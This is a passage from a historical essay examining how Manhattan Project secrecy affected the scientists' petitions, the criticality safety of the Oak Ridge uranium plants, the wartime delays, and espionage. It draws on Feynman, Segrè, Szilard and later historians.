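Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had formed to advise on atomic energy. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton belonged to its scientific panel and was allowed to tell his colleagues in Chicago that the committee existed. He seems not to have told them what it would recommend.

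Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard, therefore wrote their report to influence a recommendation that the committee had already made on 1 June. The Franck Report, dated 11 June, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control harder. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Byers concludes from the report's text that the group did not know about the committee's decision. They had not seen the committee's reasons, so they could not answer them.

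Compton sent the report to Stimson the next day with a covering memo that made clear he disagreed with it. He wrote that the report had overlooked two considerations, though according to Byers it had not, and that the scientific panel would look at it. The panel, which consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi, reported on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

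The government did consider the Franck Report, if only for a few days. But the man who delivered it also helped judge it, and the scientists who wrote it had no chance to reply. Secrecy made this hard to avoid, because very few scientists both knew enough to review the report and had access to Stimson.

Szilard next sought wider support by drafting a petition to Truman on 3 July and sending copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the accompanying letter, he compared scientists who kept silent with Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). The same day, Groves wrote to Cherwell for evidence against Szilard. Scientists at Oak Ridge were already holding meetings about the bomb, according to *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, one of the signers there. Most people at Los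 Alamos never heard of the petition. The physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled that people there trusted Oppenheimer to speak to the government for them.

The final Chicago version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, has 70 signatures, from Wigner and an assistant director of the laboratory to technicians and junior chemists. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself.

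Compton also had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the laboratory that month on how to use the weapon. Daniels (1945) explained in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he carried the questions by hand to eight section chiefs, who showed them to people one at a time. Each person put the number of their chosen option in an envelope, and Daniels collected and destroyed the question sheets. Judging by his percentages, about 150 people voted. The procedure kept the questions secret, but it also meant that people voted without meeting to discuss the options.

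The petition was about a secret weapon, so the signers could not publish it or take it to most members of Congress. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as "Secret". Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

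Groves believed that the petition endangered the project and its secrecy. He also had a personal interest in the petition failing. In March 1945 the under secretary of war had asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. In the record Byers quotes, Groves answered that he had heard no such rumours, and that backing out would cause chaos and damage the reputations of everyone who had supported or allowed the project.

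A faster route to Truman would probably not have changed his decision, since his advisers had already considered a demonstration and rejected it. But it would have let him know that 70 people who had helped make the bomb objected to using it without warning. Under the rules, Groves, as head of the project, controlled whether their objection reached the president.

After the war, officials drew up two lists of the petition's signers, marking each one "Important" or "Not Important" and often noting when they had left the project. Dannen thinks the lists were for retaliation. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the lists do not show that anyone lost a job for signing. There is stronger evidence of retaliation against Szilard. He wanted to work on peaceful uses of atomic energy at Argonne National Laboratory, the successor to the Chicago laboratory, but was rejected. The Department of Energy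 attributes this largely to Groves's continuing influence.

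## Did secrecy endanger the Oak Ridge plants?

The Chicago scientists complained mainly that the need-to-know rules slowed their work and kept them out of decisions. At Oak Ridge the rules also made a deadly accident more likely. Chemists at the Y-12 plant were preparing to handle enriched uranium in water. Two physicists who had inspected the plant recalled later that the staff did not know this could start a chain reaction.

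### Why wet uranium is more dangerous

Fission releases fast neutrons, but in water they collide with hydrogen nuclei and slow down. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, so sustaining a chain reaction takes far less uranium-235 in a water solution than in dry metal.

In 1945 Richard Feynman, a young theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, gave Oak Ridge's engineers a simple rule for estimating the danger. Galison (1998), in *Feynman's War*, a study that draws on the laboratory's archives, reports that a system was critical when

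2.15 × *U* × *F* = 1

*U* is the fraction of fast neutrons that slow down fully before they escape. *F* is the fraction of those slow neutrons that cause another fission. The 2.15 is the average number of new fast neutrons Feynman assumed per fission. If three-quarters of the neutrons slow down inside a tank, the reaction sustains itself once about 62 percent of those slow neutrons cause a fission.

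Water raises *U*. Enrichment raises *F*, and cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, lowers it. Shape matters because neutrons escape more easily from a thin, flat tank than from a round one. According to Feynman's charts, a slab of solution at 8 percent enrichment was safe up to 13.12 centimetres thick, whatever its length and width. Spacing matters because a neutron that escapes from one tank can enter the next.

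*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the critical mass of pure uranium-235 as 46 kilograms. A government table, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, lists a slightly larger sphere of less pure metal that went critical in 1954. In April 1944, Feynman gave Oak Ridge much lower limits for solutions.

| Material | Amount | What the figure means |
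|---|---|---|
| Pure uranium-235 metal, dry | 46 kg | Critical mass |
| Metal with 93% uranium-235, dry | 53 kg | Went critical in an accident |
| Uranium with 5% uranium-235, in water | 30 pounds (about 14 kg) | Feynman's safe limit |
| Uranium with 50% uranium-235, in water without cadmium | 350 g | Feynman's safe limit |

The dry figures are amounts that do go critical, while Feynman's limits include a safety margin, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of water. Even so, a manager who allowed 20 kilograms in a storeroom because a dry bomb needed about that much would have allowed more than fifty times Feynman's limit for the richer solution. A storeroom that was safe while the uranium stayed dry could become dangerous after a flood.

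The main danger in an accident of this kind was a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby, not an explosion like the one at Hiroshima. As a solution heats up, it expands and forms bubbles, which tends to slow the reaction. Kimpland, Grove and colleagues (2021) therefore simulate the neutrons and the movement of the material together in *Critical Assemblies*. The government table records no physical damage from the two Los Alamos accidents of 1945 and 1946, each of which killed a scientist.

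### What Segrè found

In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave some thirty years later, Feynman told how the problem came to light. The staff at Oak Ridge were just starting to produce tiny amounts of enriched uranium and could not measure the enrichment correctly, even with instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè wanted to go and see what they were doing wrong. The Army objected because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted.

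As Emilio Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified, and whether it might explode. The workers had not considered that it could. According to Feynman, the Army took their alarm as proof that it should not have let any information reach them.

Feynman said that even the senior people at Oak Ridge did not know how the bomb worked. The Army knew roughly how much material a bomb needed, and concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified uranium at one time. It did not account for water, which slows neutrons and so reduces the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction.

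Segrè (1993), in *A Mind Always in Motion*, remembered the trip differently. He wrote that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge at once to find out whether enriched uranium could build up somewhere and start a reaction. He and a colleague, Richard Dodson, went under orders not to reveal secret information. Segrè thought it better to stretch those orders than to risk a disaster. They found several "outright dangerous" spots and had them corrected. Segrè blamed compartmentalization for the local chemists' failure to consider the hazard.

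Segrè is the better witness to his own trip, since Feynman was not there. Segrè's widow also wrote that he spent months checking his memoir against his papers. But the two accounts may describe different stages of the same visit. In Feynman's version, Oppenheimer answered Segrè's discovery by telegraphing him to inspect the whole plant. Segrè may have remembered that order as the reason he went. Both men recalled that the staff were unaware of the danger and that security rules discouraged anyone from explaining it.

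### Feynman's trip to Oak Ridge

While Segrè inspected the plant, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium it could safely keep in one place. Feynman's group worked on dry powder in boxes, and Robert Christy's worked on solutions. Christy had already calculated the critical mass for the Water Boiler, a small Los Alamos reactor that used enriched uranium dissolved in water. According to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), measurements on the finished reactor agreed closely with his prediction.

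Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went instead. Feynman toured the plant and decided the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. For example, Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

Before the trip, Oppenheimer had named several technically able people at Oak Ridge and told Feynman to make sure they attended the meeting and understood the problem. If they weren't there, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. They attended, but Lieutenant Zumwalt, Feynman's escort, passed on a colonel's instruction to tell them only what to do, not how neutrons worked.

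Feynman replied that people could not obey "a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works". He then extended Oppenheimer's warning, saying Los Alamos could not accept responsibility unless Oak Ridge's staff were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes, thought about it at a window, and let him explain.

The documents in Galison's study support the outline of this story. Feynman wrote his report overnight and met Colonel Nichols, Major W. E. Kelley, Lieutenant L. R. Zumwalt and others on 25 April 1944, so the colonel at the window was probably Nichols.

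Feynman's memory is the only source for the dispute over what he was allowed to say, the green liquid, the Army's reasoning by weight and the five-minute decision. He was a practised storyteller, and these are the best parts of the story. But Segrè separately remembered orders to keep quiet, and later letters show Oak Ridge's engineers discussing neutrons with Feynman in detail, so somebody must have lifted the restriction.

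### What changed

Feynman's report covered the plant building by building, up to the final stage, where the uranium was about 90 percent uranium-235. It recommended dissolving cadmium salts in the barrels, or inserting cadmium sheets where the salts would cause chemical problems. It also called for fireproof containers, protection against floods, and storage that made it impossible to stack boxes too closely.

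Feynman recalled that the company then set up small groups to learn to do the calculations themselves, and that its engineers began redesigning the plants. A few months later he returned to check the blueprints for a new one. The engineers had designed it to keep uranium from building up if any one valve stuck. Feynman could not read the drawings, so he pointed to a symbol, hoping to learn whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes, found a fault and told him he was right. Feynman swore this was true, but there is no second witness.

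The surviving letters are better evidence that Oak Ridge's staff had begun to think about the hazard for themselves. In September 1944 J. L. Patterson, the superintendent of chemical production, wrote to Kelley, who passed the matter on to Feynman. Galison cites their letters in connection with an idea for a safety device that would release a neutron absorber when a counter signaled. Feynman replied nine days after Patterson wrote.

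In November Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff made his own estimates for waste tanks in Building 9208 and suggested coating them with cadmium. Feynman showed that this was unnecessary by imagining one tank in an endless array of identical tanks. By symmetry, the tank would receive as many neutrons from the others as it sent to them, so he could treat it as a single tank inside a partly reflecting wall.

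The engineers had already chosen an amount of uranium that would be safe even if the tank's surroundings reflected 80 percent of the escaping neutrons. Feynman estimated that the other tanks would return at most 20 percent and the floor and ceilings about 40 percent. The total of 60 percent was well within the limit, so the tanks didn't need cadmium.

The gas plant, K-25, may have been better protected from the start. *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (Callihan and Snell, 1985), two letters by physicists who had worked at Oak Ridge, describes its safety work. Dixon Callihan was "confident" that the designers had recognised the hazard early and guarded against it as far as their knowledge allowed. He wrote this forty years later and cited no design document. The plant set up a criticality safety study in 1945, and its experiments began in early 1946.

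### Secrecy or new physics?

The physics that Oak Ridge's chemists lacked had been known since the 1930s, when Fermi and Segrè patented their way of slowing neutrons. Every reactor the project built relied on slow neutrons, including one at Oak Ridge. *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (Snell and Weinberg, 1964) reports that this reactor first ran on 4 November 1943, nearly six months before Feynman's meeting. People who understood chain reactions were therefore already working on the same site as the chemists at Y-12.

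Compartmentalization was probably the main reason nobody raised the alarm sooner. To recognise the danger, someone had to see the liquid and understand the physics, and the rules made that unlikely. The chemists knew where the bottles and boxes went, but not what slow neutrons could do. Physicists at Los Alamos knew about the neutrons, but Groves had forbidden even the laboratory's colloquium to discuss engineering details from Oak Ridge. Poor planning was also to blame, because an inspection by one cleared physicist would have been enough to reveal the danger.

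The exact limits were new, so even in a completely open project Oak Ridge could have had only a warning in 1943, not a reliable table of limits. The Oak Ridge reactor started sooner than its directors expected because its staff had overestimated the critical mass. Estimates for the bomb had been just as unreliable. In February 1942 Oppenheimer and the physicist Gregory Breit calculated a critical mass of 5 kilograms for uranium-235, about a ninth of the true figure. Los Alamos did not begin to receive large pieces of pure material until late 1944, so nobody could have measured the critical mass of dry material when Feynman made his first trip.

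It is hard to say how close the plant came to an accident. Feynman said it would have blown up if nobody had paid attention, and Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* presents his trip as a possible rescue. But by Feynman's own account, the plant was making only tiny amounts of enriched uranium when Segrè visited. The greater danger would have come in the following months, as production rose, and someone else might have noticed it in time. Still, Y-12 was going to process many kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a few hundred grams in the wrong tank could have been enough to cause an accident.

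### Why people needed the reasons

Zumwalt's colonel had a reasonable case for issuing rules without explanations, since fewer people would have known the secret and the calutron operators managed well with instructions alone. But the operators had meters that showed when something was wrong. A chemist filling a tank had no such warning that it was nearly critical, and the rules could not list every way that uranium might accumulate.

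Chlorine absorbs some neutrons, so Feynman considered any likely amount of 5 percent uranium safe in solution as long as it contained four chlorine atoms for every uranium atom. But in a steam-heated oven, water from a leak could turn the uranium chloride into an oxide and separate the uranium from the chlorine that made it safe. Someone who knew that the chloride was safe, but not why, would have had no reason to worry about such a leak.

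The Army could have covered some of these cases with a stricter rule banning more than 350 grams of any enriched uranium in one container. But this would have slowed the plant badly, and a row of containers could still have been too close together. People in a hurry are also more likely to ignore a limit that seems pointless. The explanation could also save effort, as with Ruhoff's tanks, where Feynman could use it to justify leaving out a precaution.

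Explaining the hazard weakened secrecy, because anyone who learned that the uranium could sustain a chain reaction might have guessed that it was for a bomb. But the staff did not need to know how a bomb brought its fuel together, how much of it was needed or when the bomb would be ready, and Feynman's audience was a small group of managers and engineers.

Understanding the physics did not by itself keep people safe. Louis Slotin helped start the Oak Ridge reactor in 1943 and guided the gas plant's criticality experiments in early 1946. According to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, he received a fatal dose of radiation at Los Alamos on 21 May 1946 when a tool slipped during an experiment. Cadmium in a barrel, or a tank too thin to go critical, would protect even an expert who made a mistake.

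## Did compartmentalization slow the bomb?

An accident at Y-12 could have stopped the production of bomb uranium for months, but no such accident happened. Critics of compartmentalization worried more about the time the project did lose because people who could have solved a problem didn't know it existed.

In December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. James Franck had said that September that the secrecy was necessary but had a "stiff price" in talent and time, though he gave no figure. Groves denied any such loss. In his memoir, which the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, he claimed that the need-to-know rule "greatly improved overall efficiency" by keeping people on their own jobs. Franck's statement fits a delay of a week or of two years, so the size of the delay has to be worked out from the project's dates.

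### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard argued that by the autumn of 1940, American scientists between them knew enough to see that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb. He said they failed to put that knowledge together because "the two two's were in a different compartment", and that the United States learned of it from the British in mid-1941. *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Leviero's newspaper report of the hearing, adds that Szilard thought an American discovery in 1940 would most likely have produced bombs before the invasion of Europe. When a senator pressed him for a date, he guessed the spring of 1944.

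One headline blamed "unnecessary Army secrecy" for the delay, and the committee's chairman suggested that Groves might like to reply. But the Army did not take over the work until the summer of 1942, and Groves arrived that September, nearly two years after the missed discovery. In notes from February 1944, Szilard dated the ban on free discussion between uranium groups to the autumn of 1940, when Bush's civilian committee was in charge. The ban kept him and Fermi, who were studying fission at Columbia, from talking freely with Harold Urey, who was studying isotope separation there. If the ban delayed the bomb, Bush and his committee were responsible.

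Eighteen months is also longer than the gap Szilard described, which ran from the autumn of 1940 to the middle of 1941, or about nine months. An eighteen-month gap would have to run until the spring of 1942, when the programme began to expand quickly.

For much of that second period, the American government had the British result and did little with it. Ord (2022) describes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* how Lyman Briggs, head of the government's uranium committee, filed away the MAUD report without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Lawrence about the result, and both men pressed Washington to act. Briggs may have withheld the report to protect a secret, or because he did not understand its importance.

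It is also doubtful that the barrier at Columbia caused the original failure. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb of pure uranium-235 could be small. American physicists could still talk fairly freely then and for about six months afterwards, but they did not reach the same conclusion, even though they were thinking about bombs. Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended the uranium committee's first meeting in October 1939, and its report, according to the Smyth Report on Atomic Archive, mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility.

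Part of the difficulty concerned the speed of the neutrons. Uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones, so a bomb that used slow neutrons seemed natural. But in such a bomb, heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Ord writes that the American programme overlooked this for two years, and that the Germans probably overlooked it too. In Gosling's account, however, the Americans already knew in early 1940 that a bomb needed fast neutrons, but could not test whether uranium-235 would sustain a fast chain reaction because they had no enriched samples.

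Gosling's version supports Szilard a little, since closer contact with the people separating isotopes might have produced a sample sooner. However, a committee meant to review the whole programme also missed the point, discussing the bomb only in connection with slow neutrons. Bush had requested the review from the National Academy of Sciences in the spring of 1941, and Compton chaired the committee, which included Lawrence. Gosling reports that on 17 May it forecast radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943, reactors for ships in three or four years, and a bomb no earlier than 1945. In July a second committee, which Bush had told to consider the engineering, endorsed the report and could promise no immediate applications. Compartmentalization is a poor explanation here, because the reviewers could presumably have asked any group for its results.

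Szilard also overstated how open the British were. British officials at first excluded Frisch and Peierls from the MAUD committee because they came from enemy countries, even though the two men's paper had prompted its creation.

Money was another obstacle. Szilard complained in 1944 that the scientists had lacked adequate funds from October 1939 to December 1941. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it fully committed to the bomb, and $1.8 billion in the three years after. The money might have come sooner if American scientists had made a calculation like the British one. They would still have had to persuade a country at peace, and probably Fermi as well, since Oliphant found in 1941 that Fermi was interested in reactors, not bombs.

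The ban at Columbia could therefore have caused no delay, or a delay of up to about nine months. Szilard's larger figure includes delays from slow committees and small budgets.

### When a delay matters

A bomb needs both a working design and enough fuel, and the later of the two sets the date. Engineers call the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date the critical path. Suppose the designers will finish *s* days before the fuel is ready. If something delays them by *d* days, the bomb is late by

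max(0, *d* − *s*)

days. With 80 days to spare, a 60-day delay in the design costs nothing and a 100-day delay costs 20 days. A delay in the fuel costs its full length.

In 1940 there was no spare time of this kind, because work on the design and the plants couldn't start until someone decided to build a bomb. Each month lost then probably delayed the bomb by close to a month, so losing even a few months at Columbia could have mattered more than anything Groves did later. By 1944 the work had split into several paths, and the two bombs were in very different positions.

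| | Uranium gun bomb | Plutonium implosion bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Main plant begins production | Early 1944 (Y-12) | September 1944 (first Hanford reactor) |
| Los Alamos settles the design | February 1945 | February 1945 |
| Everything but the fuel is ready | Early May 1945 | July 1945 |
| Los Alamos finishes the fuel parts | 24 July 1945 | Early July 1945 |
| First explosion | 6 August 1945 | 16 July 1945 |

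The gun bomb was ready, except for its uranium, about eleven weeks before the uranium was. Secrecy could therefore have held up the gun's designers for two months without delaying the bombing of Hiroshima, but any time lost producing uranium at Oak Ridge would have delayed the bomb. Groves understood this, and at the end of 1944 he told Marshall that the first gun bomb should be ready about 1 August 1945, depending on how quickly Oak Ridge could produce uranium.

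Many of Oak Ridge's delays had nothing to do with secrecy. The first big magnets at Y-12 broke down soon after they started running. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt bridging the silver bands of its coil, which they blamed on the manufacturer's poor cleanliness. The gas plant was delayed because nobody could make a good enough porous barrier in quantity. By the spring of 1944, both plants were so far behind that Groves was open to help from the Navy.

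### The Navy's thermal diffusion plant

Philip Abelson, a physicist who had helped discover the element neptunium, had a simpler way of enriching uranium, called liquid thermal diffusion. He put a liquid uranium compound under pressure into the narrow space between two vertical pipes, one inside the other. Steam heated the inner pipe and water cooled the outer one. As Gosling explains, the lighter uranium-235 tended to collect near the hot wall, and the liquid's circulation gradually carried it to the top of the column. The columns had no moving parts, and taller ones separated the isotopes better.

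The government's uranium committee looked at Abelson's method in 1940 and decided not to pursue it. In June 1941 he moved to the Naval Research Laboratory, which wanted nuclear power for submarines. The Navy gave him $100,000, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But Roosevelt had made the bomb an Army programme and told its leaders to keep the Navy out of their deliberations, so Abelson continued separately.

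The people at the top did know about Abelson's work on thermal diffusion. Bush and Conant received reports on it in the summer of 1942 and concluded that it would take too long to contribute much, according to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*. Groves looked into thermal diffusion before any other separation method. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), he explained that it was unsuitable "as an independent process" because it needed so much steam. He put its rough minimum cost at two billion dollars, about what the whole Manhattan Project ended up spending. Bush visited Abelson in January 1943 and encouraged the Navy to support him more generously. A review soon afterwards recommended expanding the work but not substituting it for gaseous diffusion.

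These were sensible answers to the question of whether thermal diffusion could make bomb uranium by itself. But a method far too expensive for all of the enrichment can still be useful for the first small part of it. Feeding the calutrons slightly enriched uranium would make them more productive, and nobody seems to have taken up this idea until 1944.

By then Groves had stopped following the Navy's progress. Abelson had begun building a 100-column plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard that January, and word of it reached Los Alamos indirectly. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, he recalled being told to bring a summary of his work to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight one evening. He gave it to William "Deak" Parsons, a naval officer from Los Alamos (not William B. Parsons, the District's security chief). In another account from the museum, Abelson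 informed Oppenheimer through a memo to Teller, and he may have done both.

In late April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves, suggesting that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could feed Y-12 until the gas plant was working. Groves saw the point at once and sent a group to Philadelphia, which found that Oak Ridge could run a similar plant on steam from the gas plant's almost completed power station. Groves ordered 2,142 columns, more than twenty times as many as Abelson had, and gave the contractor ninety days. The museum says that the plant, S-50, took 69 days to complete. But its pipes leaked badly over the winter, and it was not fully running until March 1945.

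S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71 percent to about 0.89 percent. The difference looks tiny, but a calutron can handle only so much uranium a day, so its output of uranium-235 rises roughly in step with the share in its feed:

0.89 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.25

With this better feed, the first-stage calutrons could collect the same amount of uranium-235 in about 80 percent of the time. If collecting enough for a bomb would have taken a year at a steady rate without it, the better feed would have shortened the work by about ten weeks.

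That is an optimistic limit. The calutrons' output rose steeply in the last months, when the gas plant was also supplying them with enriched material, and S-50 started too late to help with most of the work. The usual estimate is that S-50 brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week. An earlier plant would have needed its own steam supply, and it could not have helped the calutrons until they were running in early 1944. A reasonable guess is that the late start cost several weeks. Groves conceded in his memoir that a larger plant, begun much sooner, would have appreciably increased production in June and July 1945. At Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954, he said that failing to treat thermal diffusion as part of the whole process was one of his greatest regrets.

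Compartmentalization was only partly to blame. It kept Abelson away from the people who knew what Y-12 needed, and he had to get around official channels to reach Oppenheimer. But Bush, Conant and Groves already knew about both the Navy's columns and the Army's calutrons, and they did not think of combining them. This is a weakness of a system in which a few busy people have to make all the connections. If Abelson and Lawrence's engineers had been able to compare notes in early 1943, they would have had a good chance of thinking of the combination.

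### The plutonium bomb had two bottlenecks

In July 1945 Los Alamos was still selecting explosive castings good enough for the implosion test while it finished the plutonium core. Because the explosives and the plutonium were ready at almost the same time, having only one of them a month earlier would not have brought the test forward by much. The project would have had to speed up both Hanford's plutonium deliveries and the work on the explosives.

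Several of Szilard's complaints are hard to translate into a delay of the bomb. He counted five months lost because a committee moved an experimental reactor from the Chicago area to Tennessee. The reactor was due to start in May 1943 but did not run until November. This delay did affect the bomb's design. Segrè used plutonium from the reactor to discover that a plutonium gun would fail, so with an earlier start, Los Alamos could have turned to implosion several months sooner. But the first Hanford plutonium did not reach Los Alamos until February 1945, and there was not enough for a core until late spring, so an implosion design ready in February would have had to wait months for the plutonium.

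Secrecy did not cause this delay either. The Chicago scientists knew about the plan and objected to it, but the committee overruled them. The same is true of the four months that Szilard said the project lost with Stone and Webster, the engineering firm the Army first chose to build the plutonium plant. The scientists thought it was the wrong firm and said so freely in the laboratory, but nobody with the power to change the contract listened.

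Szilard's best example of a failure to share information is the fuel for the Hanford reactors. Workers had to seal tens of thousands of pieces of uranium in aluminium cans, because any water that leaked in would make the uranium swell. Szilard said that Chicago stopped work on several technical questions in early 1943 because its scientists understood that DuPont was handling them. At the end of the year they discovered that DuPont had not solved them, and they had to start again. In February 1944, four months before the plant was due to open, nobody had settled how to make the cans.

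The first reactor started in late September 1944, nearly four months behind that schedule. Better communication about the cans might have recovered some of this time. But Szilard described confusion over who was responsible, not a rule that stopped DuPont and Chicago from discussing the cans. The explosives would also have limited how much an earlier start could help.

### The break with the British

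The British had given the Americans the most useful early result, and in late 1942 the Americans began to shut them out. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, many British visitors thought compartmentalization had already made efficient work impossible and were surprised to learn that Groves planned more of it.

The Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from Britain, but they had other reasons. They were now doing most of the work, and Bush and Conant suspected that Britain wanted the information for its own nuclear industry after the war. In January 1943 the Americans stopped most of the exchange of information. Roosevelt and Churchill restored it at Quebec in August, and British scientists began arriving at the American sites in large numbers at the end of the year.

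The interruption could have delayed the uranium bomb if British experts on gaseous diffusion had been able to fix the gas plant's barrier. When they reviewed it that winter, they thought a new type of barrier would be better in the long run, but doubted that the Americans could switch to it in time. Groves switched anyway, and the plant worked. This gives little reason to think the British would have saved him much time if he had consulted them in the spring.

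The visitors might have made more difference to implosion. Geoffrey Taylor and James Tuck both contributed to the design in 1944 and could have begun thinking about it earlier. But in the first half of 1943, Los Alamos had only just opened and still expected to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, so the visitors might well have spent those months on something else.

According to Leviero, Szilard also told the senators that security rules had stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a more efficient process of their own. Even if he was right about the process, the restriction could not have delayed the wartime bombs much, because the American plants were already under construction and Canada supplied no plutonium for the weapons. The restriction probably hurt Britain's own nuclear programme more than it hurt the Manhattan Project.

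### Groves, Goldberg and the engineers

Groves claimed that compartmentalization saved time, and Szilard's notes give that claim some support. They describe a project that a stricter manager might have stopped sooner. In April 1943 the Chicago laboratory began designing a heavy-water reactor. It brought in many of Urey's people, and two of its managers asked for another 130 chemists and engineers. In August officials in Washington ordered the work to stop. By then Fermi and Wigner, who supported this type of reactor, had concluded that the effort was too badly organised to succeed. The scientists lost four months and a good deal of enthusiasm, but this did not delay the bomb, because Hanford's water-cooled reactors worked.

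Groves could reasonably argue that people with a wide view of the project had used it to find interesting work for themselves. But the reactor was also insurance, because in April 1943 nobody knew that Hanford would succeed. Groves also never compared two similar laboratories under different rules. Los Alamos is the obvious comparison, and it weakens his case for compartmentalization, because it allowed more internal discussion than his other sites and redesigned the plutonium bomb in a year.

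The historian Stanley Goldberg made a different argument in Groves's favour. Isenstein (1995) notes in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* that when Goldberg was writing in the 1990s, most accounts of the project portrayed the general as a small-minded Army bureaucrat. Goldberg complained that they made too much of the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos. He and Groves both thought science was only one of the project's many components. If they were right, scientists who treated their own part as the whole would overestimate how much the project suffered when the rules slowed them down.

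The spending supports his view. According to Ord, separating isotopes took about 60 percent of the budget. The gas plant alone took 27 percent, and nearly nine-tenths of that went to construction. Much of the time between 1942 and 1945 went into pouring concrete and installing pumps, which a freer exchange of physics would not have sped up.

Hanford is an even better example. DuPont's engineers added about a third more fuel channels than the Chicago design required, as a safety margin. Szilard thought DuPont was wasting time and materials on illusory safety, and that most of its changes to Wigner's design had proved pointless. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it shut itself down within a day or so. Physicists worked out that a fission product, xenon-135, was absorbing neutrons. The reactor could overcome this only with more uranium, and the extra channels had room for it.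 Without them, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactors, which could have taken many months.

Goldberg's point does not show that secrecy was harmless, because a task that takes a small share of the money can still hold up everything else. Oppenheimer's letter about thermal diffusion cost almost nothing and changed how the project used plants that had taken over half its budget. Physicists also had to explain xenon to the engineers at Hanford and slow neutrons to the chemists at Oak Ridge. The rules applied to engineers too. If a pump designer lost a month because he could not find out what gas the pump would handle, that month was a delay caused by secrecy, even if no scientist complained about it.

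### Why nobody can give a total

No one can do more than put rough limits on particular delays. The civilian ban at Columbia could have caused a delay of up to nine months, though quite possibly a much shorter one. The late start on thermal diffusion probably delayed the uranium bomb by several weeks. People also lost time to the break with the British and the confusion over the Hanford cans, but there is no good way to work out how much later, if at all, this made the bomb.

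These figures cannot be added to get a total delay. Two simultaneous delays on different paths may have set the project back no more than one of them would have, and a delay on the plutonium bomb may have had no effect unless something also delayed its explosives. The effect also depends on which bomb was delayed. The United States had a working bomb as soon as either type was ready, so saving several weeks at Oak Ridge would have made the uranium bomb the first, perhaps in June 1945. Saving the same time on the plutonium bomb would have moved the July test earlier but possibly left the date of the Hiroshima bombing unchanged.

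A full account would also have to subtract whatever time secrecy saved, which nobody has a way to measure. Groves could decide quickly because Congress was not asking questions, and he might have lost weeks to hearings in a more open project.

The largest uncertainty is whether compartmentalization kept scientists from having useful ideas. In 1944 Szilard wrote that both main enrichment methods were clumsy, and that scientists would probably have found something faster and cheaper if more of them had known the basic facts. He admitted that no one could say in advance who would invent it. He expected to learn what the project had missed once the restrictions were lifted, or if the Germans turned out to have a much better method.

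The Germans had nothing of the kind, but he was right that a better method existed. The wartime teams had tried to separate uranium in centrifuges and given up. According to Ord, small groups in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work after the war, with about fifty times the efficiency of other methods, using engineering techniques that already existed. Ord attributes the wartime failure to the teams settling on a basic design too early and only tinkering with it. Compartmentalization may have contributed, since the Columbia contracts of November 1940 had barred Fermi and Szilard from learning about the Navy's centrifuge work, but it is unclear whether an outsider would have corrected the mistake.

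## Did compartmentalization stop leaks and spies?

The project's leaders accepted the delays from compartmentalization because they expected it to keep the bomb secret. As far as anyone knows, Germany and Japan learned nothing useful about the bomb before Hiroshima, and most Americans didn't know about it either. But the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, had several informants inside the project, and in August 1949 it tested a copy of the plutonium bomb.

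Wellerstein similarly argues in *Restricted Data* that the security system was effective against the Axis powers and kept politicians, the public and most of the scientists from seeing the whole project, but did not keep out spies working for an ally.

### Careless talk

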